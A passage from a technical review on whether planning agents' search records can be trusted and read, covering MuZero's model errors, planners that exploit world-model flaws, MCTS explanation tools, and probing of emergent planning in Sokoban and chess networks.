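He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two tasks, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to take them. The less likely the sequence, the larger the error. This pattern held in all three tasks and seemed to become clearer with more training, probably because the model learns from what the agent does and so gets few examples of what the agent avoids.

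The predictions for rejected options are therefore usually the least reliable part of a MuZero record. If the vacuum cleaner almost never cleans the kitchen on a low battery, its model has little data on what happens when it does. The kitchen's row could show "stranded after four minutes" mainly because the robot hasn't tried cleaning there on a low battery since early in training.

The model also gave inaccurate values for behaviour better than the agent's own. When He and colleagues used a model from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later policy, the errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander were large. A search record from an early model might therefore show a low score for a good plan.

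To test how much the search relied on the prior to avoid these errors, He and colleagues gave every action an equal prior. They also replaced the value estimates at the edge of the tree with random play inside the model. This search worked to some degree in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In a separate Cart Pole test, simulations guided by the prior had smaller prediction errors than those guided by equal priors. The prior thus keeps the search among actions whose results the model can predict. He and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to agents trained with additional losses. Such losses would include some that make states readable.

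Their finding seems to contradict the earlier warning that a planner's chosen action is the suspect one because a search for high scores also finds the model's largest overestimates. Which row deserves more suspicion depends on the planner. MuZero's prior mostly confines the search to familiar actions, while a planner that samples freely is not limited in this way.

Averaging can also reduce the error in MuZero's scores. Guei and colleagues found that single value predictions in Go became less accurate further into the future, but that averaging 15 or 30 of them made the error much smaller, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Averaging made no difference in Pong, which suggests that the errors there were mostly in the same direction. So an average in a search tree can be accurate even if one branch below it is absurd, but averaging many branches doesn't guarantee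 accuracy.

### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

Many newer robot planners search in rounds, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested the effect of continuing this search by executing the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round.

In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door to reach the next room. A planner using the world model DINO-WM succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30. Throughout those extra rounds, the model predicted that the plan was getting closer to the goal. The planner's final plans failed on 52% of the problems it had solved at some point. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

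A person reading the logs would have had little chance of spotting the failed plans. On Wall, the predicted distance to the goal separated failed plans from successful ones with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted final states also lay within the same distance of the training data as almost all real images. The blurry pictures in Guei and colleagues' Gomoku tree were a useful warning, but searching hard for a plan that is predicted to succeed tends to select failures that look normal.

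A labelling error caused the problem on Wall. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model learned both, and the planner found plans that exploited the contradiction. After Tian and colleagues corrected the labels and retrained the model, success rose to 82%. The original logs failed only the accuracy test. The false predictions did cause the actions, so comparing those predictions with the results revealed the fault.

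Tian and colleagues also offer a remedy that doesn't require retraining the world model. A small extra network estimates how far the agent moved between two successive predicted states. If the estimate differs from the planned movement, the plan gets a worse score. For the vacuum cleaner, a plan to drive one metre would score worse if the predicted images showed the room shifting by two. This check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and added 0.2% to the planning time. It did not significantly help the six planners that seldom lost solutions, and success for one of them fell from 67% to 52%.

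A planner can pick a bad option for reasons other than wrong predictions. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) executed 64 of the planner's candidates in each of 144 episodes per task. On PointMaze, where the agent pushes a ball through a maze, a short search found at least one successful candidate in 130 episodes, but the candidate with the best score succeeded in only 81.

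Zhang and Li then scored the same candidates again, replacing the predicted image with the image each candidate actually led to. They measured how much worse the top-scored candidate was than the best one, with 0 for always picking the best and 1 for picking at random. On PointMaze this measure fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so the predictions had caused most of the bad choices. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so similarity to the goal image was a poor way to score candidates there even with perfect predictions.

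Their results also show that an investigator reading a long log would learn more from the candidates the planner dropped early than from those in the last round. After a search of 30 rounds with 300 candidates each, the top-scored candidate on PointMaze succeeded 76% of the time and a random candidate from the last round 77%. The earlier rounds had already removed most of the bad options, so the small score differences in the last round explained almost nothing about which candidates succeeded.

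A model's average prediction error doesn't show whether a search record is misleading. A planner needs to know which option is better, and a model with a low average error can still get this wrong. For example, a model could predict the vacuum cleaner's remaining battery accurately on average but be wrong about which of two options would leave more charge.

| | After the kitchen | After the bedroom | Mean squared error | Option with more battery left |
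|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real result | 10% | 14% | | Bedroom |
| Model A | 0% | 4% | 100 | Bedroom |
| Model B | 13% | 11% | 9 | Kitchen |

Model A is far less accurate but ranks the rooms correctly, because its error is the same for both. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of four kinds of world model on four tasks into a part shared by all the options and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the differing part improved the ranking more than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. But in a separate test on another model, LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks.

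In a more extreme case, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of LeWorldModel whose one-step prediction errors differ by a factor of seven. For distant goals, planning with the two most accurate versions worked worse than acting at random. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), traces the difficulty with distant goals to how the planner scores outcomes, not to the predictions.

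### How the prior decides which options get examined

In the earlier example, the vacuum cleaner's search had run nine simulations and had not yet tried the kitchen. If all three options had a prior of one third and everything else stayed the same, the scores would be very different.

| Option | Visits | Average value | Score with the original priors | Score with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
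| Return to the dock | 6 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.40 + 1.25 × ⅓ × 3/7 = 0.58 |
| Clean the bedroom | 3 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 + 1.25 × ⅓ × 3/4 = 0.81 |
| Clean the kitchen | 0 | None | 0.375 | 0 + 1.25 × ⅓ × 3/1 = 1.25 |

The kitchen moves from last place to first, and the tenth simulation tries it, only because the network's immediate guess about whether it was worth considering has changed.

A low visit count can therefore mean that an option's simulations went badly or that the search barely explored it. With the original priors, the dock received two-thirds of the visits even though the bedroom had the higher average value. Someone who saw only the visit counts would probably conclude that the robot had simulated both options and found docking better. That explanation fails the causal test because, although the counts produced the action, the prior produced much of the difference between them.

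A very low prior can keep a search from trying an option at all. If the kitchen's prior were 0.01 and the other averages stayed the same, the search would first try it after about 1,500 simulations, nearly twice as many as MuZero runs for a move in Go. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in this selection rule and says it can make a search miss tactical traps. The paper's own search algorithm loosens overly narrow priors early on, so that unlikely moves get some visits. In tournaments, it scored 508.9 against the standard rule's 508.1, with margins of error about as large as the gap.

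Whether the search tries an option also depends on the starting value it assigns to untried options, which was 0 in the example. With a starting value of 0.40, the kitchen's original score would have been 0.775, just behind the bedroom's 0.781, and the search would have tried the kitchen on the eleventh simulation.

Logging the prior is easy because the search already stores it. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the chess program Leela Chess Zero keeps the prior, visit count and average value for every legal move. An engineer who saves all three, along with the starting value for untried moves, can see when the visits merely follow the prior. The record then adds little to the probabilities a reactive policy would have produced.

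An engineer can rerun a search with equal priors to test the prior's effect, but equal priors would often be a bad permanent setting because the search would run more simulations of unfamiliar actions, for which He and colleagues found the model least accurate. The designer of a MuZero-style agent has to choose between a record that omits some options and one that includes unreliable predictions about them.

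Planners without a learned prior can also rarely try some kinds of action. DINO-WM's model reads actions in blocks of five, but its standard planner draws each of the five independently. Random pushes to the left and right mostly cancel out, so few candidates move steadily in one direction. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, calculated that only 4.7% of the blocks in the first round have an average movement along a given axis at least as large as the typical spread in the training data.

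Yin and colleagues changed the planner to draw one action per block and hold it for all five steps, which raised that figure to 37%. With the same models, scoring and number of simulations, failures across nine combinations of model and task dropped from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. They conclude that the search, not the model, caused at least 55% of the original failures, or at least 38% after allowing for chance. On Push-T, the original planner scored 9,000 candidates each time it planned, so a log of its search could look exhaustive yet contain hardly any of the kind of movement that would have worked.

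### Values at the edge of the tree

The value estimate at the end of a simulation stands in for all the rewards that might follow, and a decision can depend entirely on it. In the vacuum cleaner's first planning table, docking had a predicted reward of 0, so its entire score of 27 was the discounted value estimate. If the estimate had been 28 instead of 30, docking would have scored 25.2 and the robot would have cleaned the bedroom, which scored 26.

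A search's dependence on value estimates falls slowly as it looks further ahead. Guei and colleagues used a discount factor (γ) of 0.997 for their Atari agents, so a value estimate five steps ahead keeps 98.5% of its weight and one 30 steps ahead keeps 91%. In a long game, most of the future reward comes later than the search has time to reach.

These estimates easily pass the causal test, since changing one can change the action, but they fail the readability test because nobody can tell from an estimate of 30 which future the robot expected. They may also be inaccurate. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives an example from AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor. In one position, the network's policy output picked a winning move while its value output predicted a loss, so a reader of that search would have seen a false reason to avoid the right move.

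Researchers have found both overestimated and underestimated values in TD-MPC2, a robot planner that adds a value estimate to the end of each rollout. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that planners of this type persistently overestimate values. It attributes this to a mismatch between the planner, which collects the training data, and the separate policy network whose actions the value estimate is supposed to judge. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that a TD-MPC2 trained without planning, when tested on a stronger agent's actions, predicted values that were much too low and nearly the same for every episode. Training with planning made the errors much smaller, though the values were still too low. A reader therefore can't correct the values in such a record by subtracting a fixed amount.

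Planners that only compare predicted images with a goal image avoid opaque values, but their range is limited. According to *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), such a model can guide planning only when the target is close to the end of the imagined trajectory. If the goal is much further away, the log will still show a ranking of the candidates, but the ranking may have little to do with which one leads to the goal.

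An engineer can at least save the simulated rewards separately from the final value estimate, so that a reader can see how much of each score came from simulated steps. Searching deeper would replace part of the estimate with visible steps, but He and colleagues' results suggest that later steps would be less accurate. In a small problem, a belief map could also break down the 30, if the robot had learned one.

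### Comparing predictions with results

The most direct protection against false predictions is to compare them with what happened. After each action, the vacuum cleaner can store the battery level it predicted next to the level it measured. After a few thousand decisions, an investigator can see which predictions to trust and roughly how far ahead. With MuZero, the engineer can compare predicted and actual rewards directly, but to compare states, they must decode the predicted state or encode the real observation.

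This covers only the actions the robot took, which are usually the ones its model predicts best. An agent that sometimes acts at random provides a few results for the others. To check all the options in one decision, engineers need a simulator they can reset to exactly the same starting state, as Zhang and Li did. Tian and colleagues suggest a less demanding first test, which is to run the planner on about 50 problems and execute its plan after every round of the search. This shows how often the planner abandons a working plan for a bad one, but not whether a particular logged plan is bad.

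Task success is a poor substitute for these checks, because a planner that replans after each step can recover from its own mistakes. In Zhang and Li's PointMaze tests, the planner reached the goal in about 90% of episodes with either a short or a long search. Yet when it selected plans by score in the short search, it missed more than a third of the successes available in a single plan, and in the long search its final choice was no better than a random pick. A vacuum cleaner with a planner like this would reach its dock almost every time, even though many of the plans in its log would have failed.

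## Can people make sense of a search record?

If MuZero runs 50 simulations per action, its search trees gain about a million states over an episode of 20,000 actions. Reading one state per second would take more than eleven days without a break. A table of the options at the root is far shorter, but it can't show what the agent predicted would happen three steps ahead.

Even a short game can leave a long record. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues saved every search tree from one game of Tug of War, a strategy game built in StarCraft II. The game had only 29 decisions, but the trees contained 103,520 predicted changes from one state to the next. In 26,540 of them, an enemy base gained health, which the rules make impossible. The agent won 80 to 90% of its games, so the problem was hard to detect from its win rate.

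Researchers have tried three main ways to help people understand MCTS records: logical rules that a program checks against the tree, extra statistics that the search collects as it runs, and language models that answer questions from the saved tree.

### Checking a question against the tree

An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, built an explainer for people who dispatch shared minibuses. When a passenger asks for a ride, MCTS chooses which vehicle to send. The dispatcher can then pick a question, such as whether the passenger will arrive too late, and the program turns it into a formula:

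AG(estimated arrival ≤ requested arrival + allowed delay)

The formula uses computation tree logic, a notation for statements about branching futures. A means "on every branch", E means "on at least one branch", G means "at every point along the branch", and F means "at some point along the branch". The owner of the vacuum cleaner could use AG(battery > 0) to ask whether the robot keeps some charge throughout every simulated future, or EF(kitchen clean) to ask whether it finishes the kitchen in at least one of them.

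The program checks the formula at each state in the tree and puts the results into a prepared text. In one example, the search had simulated about 150 futures, and the passenger arrived late in about 10% of cases, by 19 to 27 minutes. The dispatcher would learn only that at least one simulated arrival was late from a plain "false". But the 10% is a share of the states in the tree, and MCTS explores some branches much more than others, so it isn't necessarily the probability of a late arrival.

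An and colleagues surveyed 82 people about five dispatching scenarios. The participants saw three explanations of each decision: a map of the vehicles and passengers, the text answers, and a picture of the search tree with its states, actions and scores. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether they understood it, found it satisfying, thought it complete and could use it to judge the planner's reliability. The text got the highest ratings on all four questions in every scenario. The picture of the tree, which was closest to the raw record, was rated lower than the map for understanding and satisfaction, even though about 60% of the participants knew at least the basics of MCTS.

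This is good evidence that people prefer text, but the survey did not test whether they understood the decisions better. Someone can agree with "I understand this explanation" and still misunderstand it. The text was also the only explanation that let people choose their own questions, which may account for some of its advantage. Most participants were unfamiliar with this kind of transport, so working dispatchers might rate the explanations differently.

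A later version, described in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025), accepts questions in the user's own words. A language model sorts each question about a decision into one of 26 types and writes the matching formula. A program then evaluates the formula on the tree, and a language model puts the result into words. On 620 test questions, the system scored 72% on an automated measure of factual consistency, compared with 42% for GPT-4o alone. The logic clearly helped, but a dispatcher still couldn't rely on many of the answers. The evaluation had no human participants.

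### Reusing statistics from the search

A logical explainer needs an expert to define terms such as "late" for each new problem. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, wanted explanations for games that nobody has studied. They worked with Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games. Their method reuses "enhancements", additions to MCTS that programmers normally make to improve its play. Each one collects statistics that a program can also turn into sentences.

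One search enhancement stores a move's average result wherever in the game it occurs, and another stores its average result as a reply to a particular move. In one position from the board game Breakthrough, three moves had clearly better general averages than the move the program chose, but the chosen move had by far the best average as a reply. A player could learn from this that the move was good because of what the opponent had just done.

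Another enhancement marks moves whose outcome the search has proved by following the game to its end. In a second Breakthrough position, the chosen move had an estimated 73% chance of winning, but the search had already proved that it would win in two turns. Such a proof is more reliable than an averaged estimate if the program has the exact rules. In a learned model such as MuZero's, a "proved" win could be false.

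Averages are easier to misread when a program puts them into words. One program's explanation of a Gomoku position describes it as balanced and gives the chosen move a 55% chance of winning. It also describes 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins, including one with an estimate of 100%. These descriptions can't all be right, because a position with even one winning move isn't balanced.

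The probable cause is a lack of simulations. The chosen move had 1,111 visits in a search of 4,671 simulations, so the other moves averaged about 16 each. A move with only one or two simulations can easily have a perfect record. The explanation gives a different statistic as the reason for the choice and omits the visit counts, which would have helped a reader see how little evidence there was for the "wins".

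Some enhancements also change which moves the search explores, so turning one on after the decision would produce a different search. An engineer who wants to use one for explanations has to turn it on beforehand. Kowalski and colleagues present worked examples as a proof of concept and have not tested the explanations on users.

### Asking a language model

Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use a language model, Llama 3.3, instead of formulas. The model identifies which state and action a question is about, then writes an answer from the visit counts, values and risks in the saved tree. They tested this on FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent has to cross ice without falling into a hole. The agent often slides in a direction it didn't choose.

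The test used 21 questions, each paired with a saved tree.

| What the researchers checked | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 18 of 21 | 85.7% |
| State in question | 20 of 21 | 95.2% |
| Action in question | 15 of 21 | 71.4% |
| Path in question | 19 of 21 | 90.5% |
| Whether the tree contains enough evidence | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| Whether the answer passes every keyword check | 15 of 21 | 71.4% |

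The perfect score for recognising when the tree lacks enough evidence came from a part of the system that follows hand-written rules and has a person in the loop, not from the language model. The sample is also very small, at 21 questions. A component that failed 10% of the time would still get them all right about once in nine tries.

The keyword checks test whether an answer mentions the agent's decision, the risk and the action the user asked about, but not whether the numbers are correct. In the sample answer that Lu and colleagues print, the user asks why the agent chose Left, which has a risk of 58.4%. The answer gives the risk of moving Down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next. It also cites Down's high risk as a reason for rejecting it, which makes sense only if the second figure is right.

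The risk may not have been a reason for the choice. According to the answer, Left also had the highest average value, and Lu and colleagues don't describe the search as using risk rates to choose. Falling into a hole would lower an action's value, so risk could have affected the choice indirectly, but a separate risk figure would then fail the causal test. An engineer could prevent the contradictory numbers by having a program copy every figure from the tree. Preventing a plausible but false reason is harder, because the engineer also has to give the language model the choice rule and check that the answer follows it.

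### When the answer needs a new search

People often ask "why not?" about options that the search hardly explored. The systems from An, Baier and colleagues and from Lu and colleagues both respond by running more simulations of that option. In one example from the minibus planner, a dispatcher asks about a different vehicle, and the program simulates 74 new situations. In 84% of them, the passenger would arrive about 33 minutes early.

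These simulations provide evidence that the planner did not have when it made its choice. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner asks why it didn't clean the kitchen, which the earlier nine-simulation search never tried because of its low prior. The explainer runs 50 simulations of the kitchen and gets an average value of 0.30, compared with 0.40 for the dock. The robot had no value for the kitchen when it chose, so the lower value can't be the reason it didn't clean the kitchen.

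If the new simulations gave the kitchen an average of 0.70, the owner would learn that the search had probably missed a better option. This would help the engineers improve the robot, but it wouldn't show the robot's estimates from that afternoon. The new result could also be wrong, because it comes from the same world model, which may be least accurate for the actions the robot avoids.

Adding the new simulations to the saved tree would also change the visit counts and averages in the nodes above them, so an engineer should keep the original tree unchanged, store the new search separately and label any answer that uses it. The minibus explainer does show the dispatcher that the 74 situations are new. A better answer would also include how many simulations the option had received before the decision.

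### What people find in a search tree

Several studies have asked people to find faults in an agent's reasoning, not just to give ratings. They used Tug of War, a game in which players buy buildings that produce soldiers and try to destroy each other's bases. The agent searches an ordinary game tree two steps deep instead of using MCTS. Each state in the tree consists of quantities a player can recognise, such as the number of soldiers and the health of each base.

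In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) showed 22 people the same decisions by the same agent. One group could explore the search tree, while the other saw only the available actions and their values, which is about as much as an agent without a world model could provide. The group with the tree made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, and 9 of them reported faults. The other group made 20 such statements, and 4 of them reported faults.

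The two groups also reported different problems. All four reports from the group without the tree questioned the agent's strategy, for example why it hadn't spent its money. People with the tree could also identify a specific false prediction, such as the wrong number of marines. This supports the idea that a search record helps people find where a decision went wrong. However, the groups were small, and the fault reports included remarks that the explanation was confusing.

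People can also infer more from a search tree than it shows. In an earlier study of 11 people by the same team, several felt sure that the agent had a long-term plan, such as destroying the enemy's bottom base, although its search looked only two steps ahead. In the larger study, 10 of the 21 people whose screen recordings Dodge and colleagues could analyse only scrolled and zoomed, and never looked beyond the first screen. The information a tool shows first may therefore matter more than the information people have to look up.

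*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest measure of success. The researchers asked 65 strategy-game players who had never taken an AI class to find 10 known faults in two of the agent's decisions. Roughly half worked however they liked, while the others followed a structured review, finishing one row of the tree at a time and writing down what had happened, why, and what they would change.

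| | Working freely | Structured review |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults found | 8% | 23% |
| Share of reports that matched a known fault | 12% | 18% |

The review nearly tripled the share of faults people found, but they still missed more than three-quarters. The task was also easier than reading a full record, because the researchers had chosen the two decisions, showed only 5 of the 20 actions searched, and exaggerated some of the faults to make them visible. On the other hand, the participants had limited time and were new to the agent.

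Experts did better by first choosing where to look. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021), five of the system's developers and designers spent about four hours examining games the agent had lost. They concentrated on the moments just before the agent's predicted chance of winning dropped. In one search tree, a badly damaged base wrongly regained health. They then wrote a script to look for the same error elsewhere and found it near the end of four of six lost games.

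In *Beyond Value*, Lam and colleagues turned this approach into a tool that searches all the saved trees for violations of a rule. Seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning wrote 126 rules in two-hour sessions that included a tutorial. Of these, 98 were correct, 12 described merely suspicious situations, and 16 were wrong. The vacuum cleaner's engineers could use a rule such as "the battery never gains charge away from the dock" to check a million states without reading them. But a rule like this needs named quantities, so the tool can't search MuZero's latent states.

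Designers can also keep the record small from the start. *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (Stein, 2021) describes a planner that estimates how likely each unexplored area is to lead to the goal, how far the robot would travel if it does, and how far if it doesn't. The explanation lists the few estimates that would have to change for the robot to go another way.

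Stein tested these explanations by applying the changes to the robot's network in 50 simulated trials where it had navigated badly. With explanations limited to four estimates, the average distance fell from 124 to 94. This is good evidence that the estimates affect the robot's behaviour, but Stein left for future work the question of how well people can use the explanations.

None of these studies measured whether people can use a search record to identify the cause of a particular decision. In the test of the reverse world model, people tried to name the cause of a failure, but they worked from generated images instead of a search record. Researchers could adapt that test by rerunning saved searches, changing one prior, prediction or value at a time to find which changes alter the action. They could then ask people to pick the cause from the original record.

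## Can an agent without an explicit planner plan inside its network, and can that be read?

Programmers who write a search can add code to save a record of it. Some networks seem to have learned something like a search during training, although nobody programmed one. An engineer might recover part of a decision record from such a network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and output.

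The most detailed evidence comes from DRC, the recurrent agent that plays Sokoban without a world model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition doesn't require a separate world model and isn't meant to cover background planning.

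### Reading arrows from activations

DRC's network has three layers. Each holds 32 activations for every square of the 8 × 8 board, arranged in a matching grid. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, and each update is called a tick.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish 3,000 games and then labelled every square at every step.

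They trained linear probes to predict these labels from a square's 32 activations. A probe has a separate set of weights w for each of the five answers and computes a score for each:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₃₂g₃₂

Here g₁ to g₃₂ are the activations, and the probe predicts the answer with the highest score. The probe has only 160 weights, too few to work out a Sokoban plan by itself, so if it predicts well, the network must already have computed most of the answer.

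For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. A single square shows only what is there now, such as a wall or a box, so they also tried probes that received the surrounding 3 × 3 squares. The table gives F1 scores using activations from the middle layer, averaged over the five answers so that "never", by far the most common one, doesn't dominate the result.

| What the probe receives | How the agent will step on | Which way a box will leave |
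|---|---|---|
| Activations, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Activations, 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Probes that read the board improve a lot when they are also given neighbouring squares, but probes that read the network's activations improve very little, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns. A more powerful predictor might do well from the board alone, since the network itself starts from the board, so the comparison shows only that the network has already done the computation.

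The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. They often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow, with more mistakes in the agent's path than in the boxes' routes.

By contrast, probes for a list of upcoming actions did barely better than the same probes on the raw board, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes. An engineer who tested only for a list would probably have concluded that DRC had no plan.

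### Watching the plan form and changing it

To see how the plan develops, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 ticks to compute without moving. The probes' predictions became more accurate over those ticks. In one level, the arrows at first led a box down into a corridor towards a nearby target. That route was impossible because the agent could not get to the left of the box to push it along the corridor. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. In other levels, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, which is called bidirectional search.

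DRC may even use its moves to gain time for this. In their earlier study of such a network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that it sometimes paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it extra computation. Those steps have no purpose on the board that would explain them.

A probe can predict well from information the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan to see whether the behaviour changed. They added a probe's weights for one answer to the activations of a square. This raises that answer's score by w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂², which is always positive.

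The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for one direction at the start of the long route. The change counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of about the same size.

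| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights sometimes worked too, and their success rates varied widely between sets, so disturbing the network may itself account for some of the successes. The differences are still large, except for box routes in the first layer. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded arrows also moved to the long route, which suggests that the agent had formed a new plan. The 200 levels of each type were 25 designs in eight orientations, so they were less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

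These results are good evidence that DRC's arrows pass the causal test. But the activations that are easiest to read don't always have the most effect on the agent's behavior. In a version of DRC with nine layers, probes read the box routes slightly better in layer 8 than in layer 6, yet changing layer 6 redirected the boxes much more often.

### Taking a Sokoban network apart

Probes show what a network stores, but not how the network computes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights of another trained DRC network. They inspected its 96 channels by hand and found that 59 hold routes. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer holds for each square, viewed as a map of the whole board. In a channel for "right", for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will move right. An engineer can read these values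 without training a probe.

The network builds a route in four steps:

1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. It extends each piece square by square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The weights for going straight on are larger than those for turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
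4. If two routes lead from the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers cut the connections through which two routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

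The path channels were also better than probes for controlling the agent. Changing the channels for box movements made the agent take a different action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers say that probes find a "predictive, not causal representation", because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This claim seems too strong for box movements, where the probe did almost as well.

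The account is incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear meaning, but the researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other trained networks. The agent usually takes a shorter route because the route's two ends meet sooner, not because the network gives it a higher score, as one might expect when training penalises every step. The researchers used this finding to make the agent take the longer of two routes. An engineer wouldn't find a comparison of route scores here like the vacuum cleaner's 27 against 26.

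### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally runs a tree search, but its policy network plays well without one. This network has 109 million parameters and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the network looks ahead to later moves before choosing the next one.

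In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run, a method called activation patching.

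Patching the square of the player's follow-up move in a middle layer had an average effect across the puzzles that would reduce a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the first move's own square and the altered square, would reduce it only to about 37%. The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. Setting its value to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar values, would reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy.

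These results come from puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. They don't claim that Leela's network looks ahead in every position.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the player's two moves after that. The signs of look-ahead were weaker for later moves and depended heavily on the type of position. Cruz says the results can't settle whether the network truly plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

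The network may find the right continuation and still play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek converted the activations at each layer into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer preferred the correct move but the final output didn't. The activations in these puzzles still showed signs of look-ahead, and a probe could predict the correct follow-up move from them with up to 79% accuracy. The last layers had switched to a safer move, often one that avoided a sacrifice.

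When the researchers reduced the network's emphasis on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. It also failed some that it had solved before, but it gained about four for every one it lost. An engineer who had decoded only the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted that the network would play the sacrifice. With MuZero's search, by contrast, the engineer knows the rule that turns the visit counts into a move.

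### Compared with a saved search

Saving a table of a search's options takes almost no work. Probes must first be trained on thousands of labelled games, although a trained probe needs only 160 multiplications to read a square. Each probe is also specific to one version of a network. When Bush and colleagues studied how DRC's plan emerged during training, they trained new probes for every saved version. A manufacturer that updates its vacuum cleaner every month would need to train new probes each time, but it could keep the same code for logging a search.

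AI agents can now do much of this research. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of agents a trained DRC network and asked them whether it planned. The agents had no access to the internet or to the results of Bush and colleagues' study. On average, the group rediscovered 75.8% of the study's 11 main findings. It did better at finding what the network stores than at changing the network's plans, and it missed the bidirectional search. The agents' language models may have seen the study in training, but that alone probably doesn't explain the result, because other systems built on the same models rediscovered at most 19.2% of the findings.

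The weaker systems seem to have failed partly because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on. Probing is generally difficult in this way because an engineer has to guess what the network represents before looking for it, whereas a search lists its options by name. A failed probe could mean that the network has no plan or that it stores one in another form.

Bush and colleagues had this problem when they trained DRC on a version of Pac-Man. The concept that had revealed the agent's planned path in Sokoban gave little evidence of a plan here. After some experimentation, they got better results by asking where the agent would go within the next 16 steps. They still weren't sure whether the network stores the directions of those steps or only the squares.

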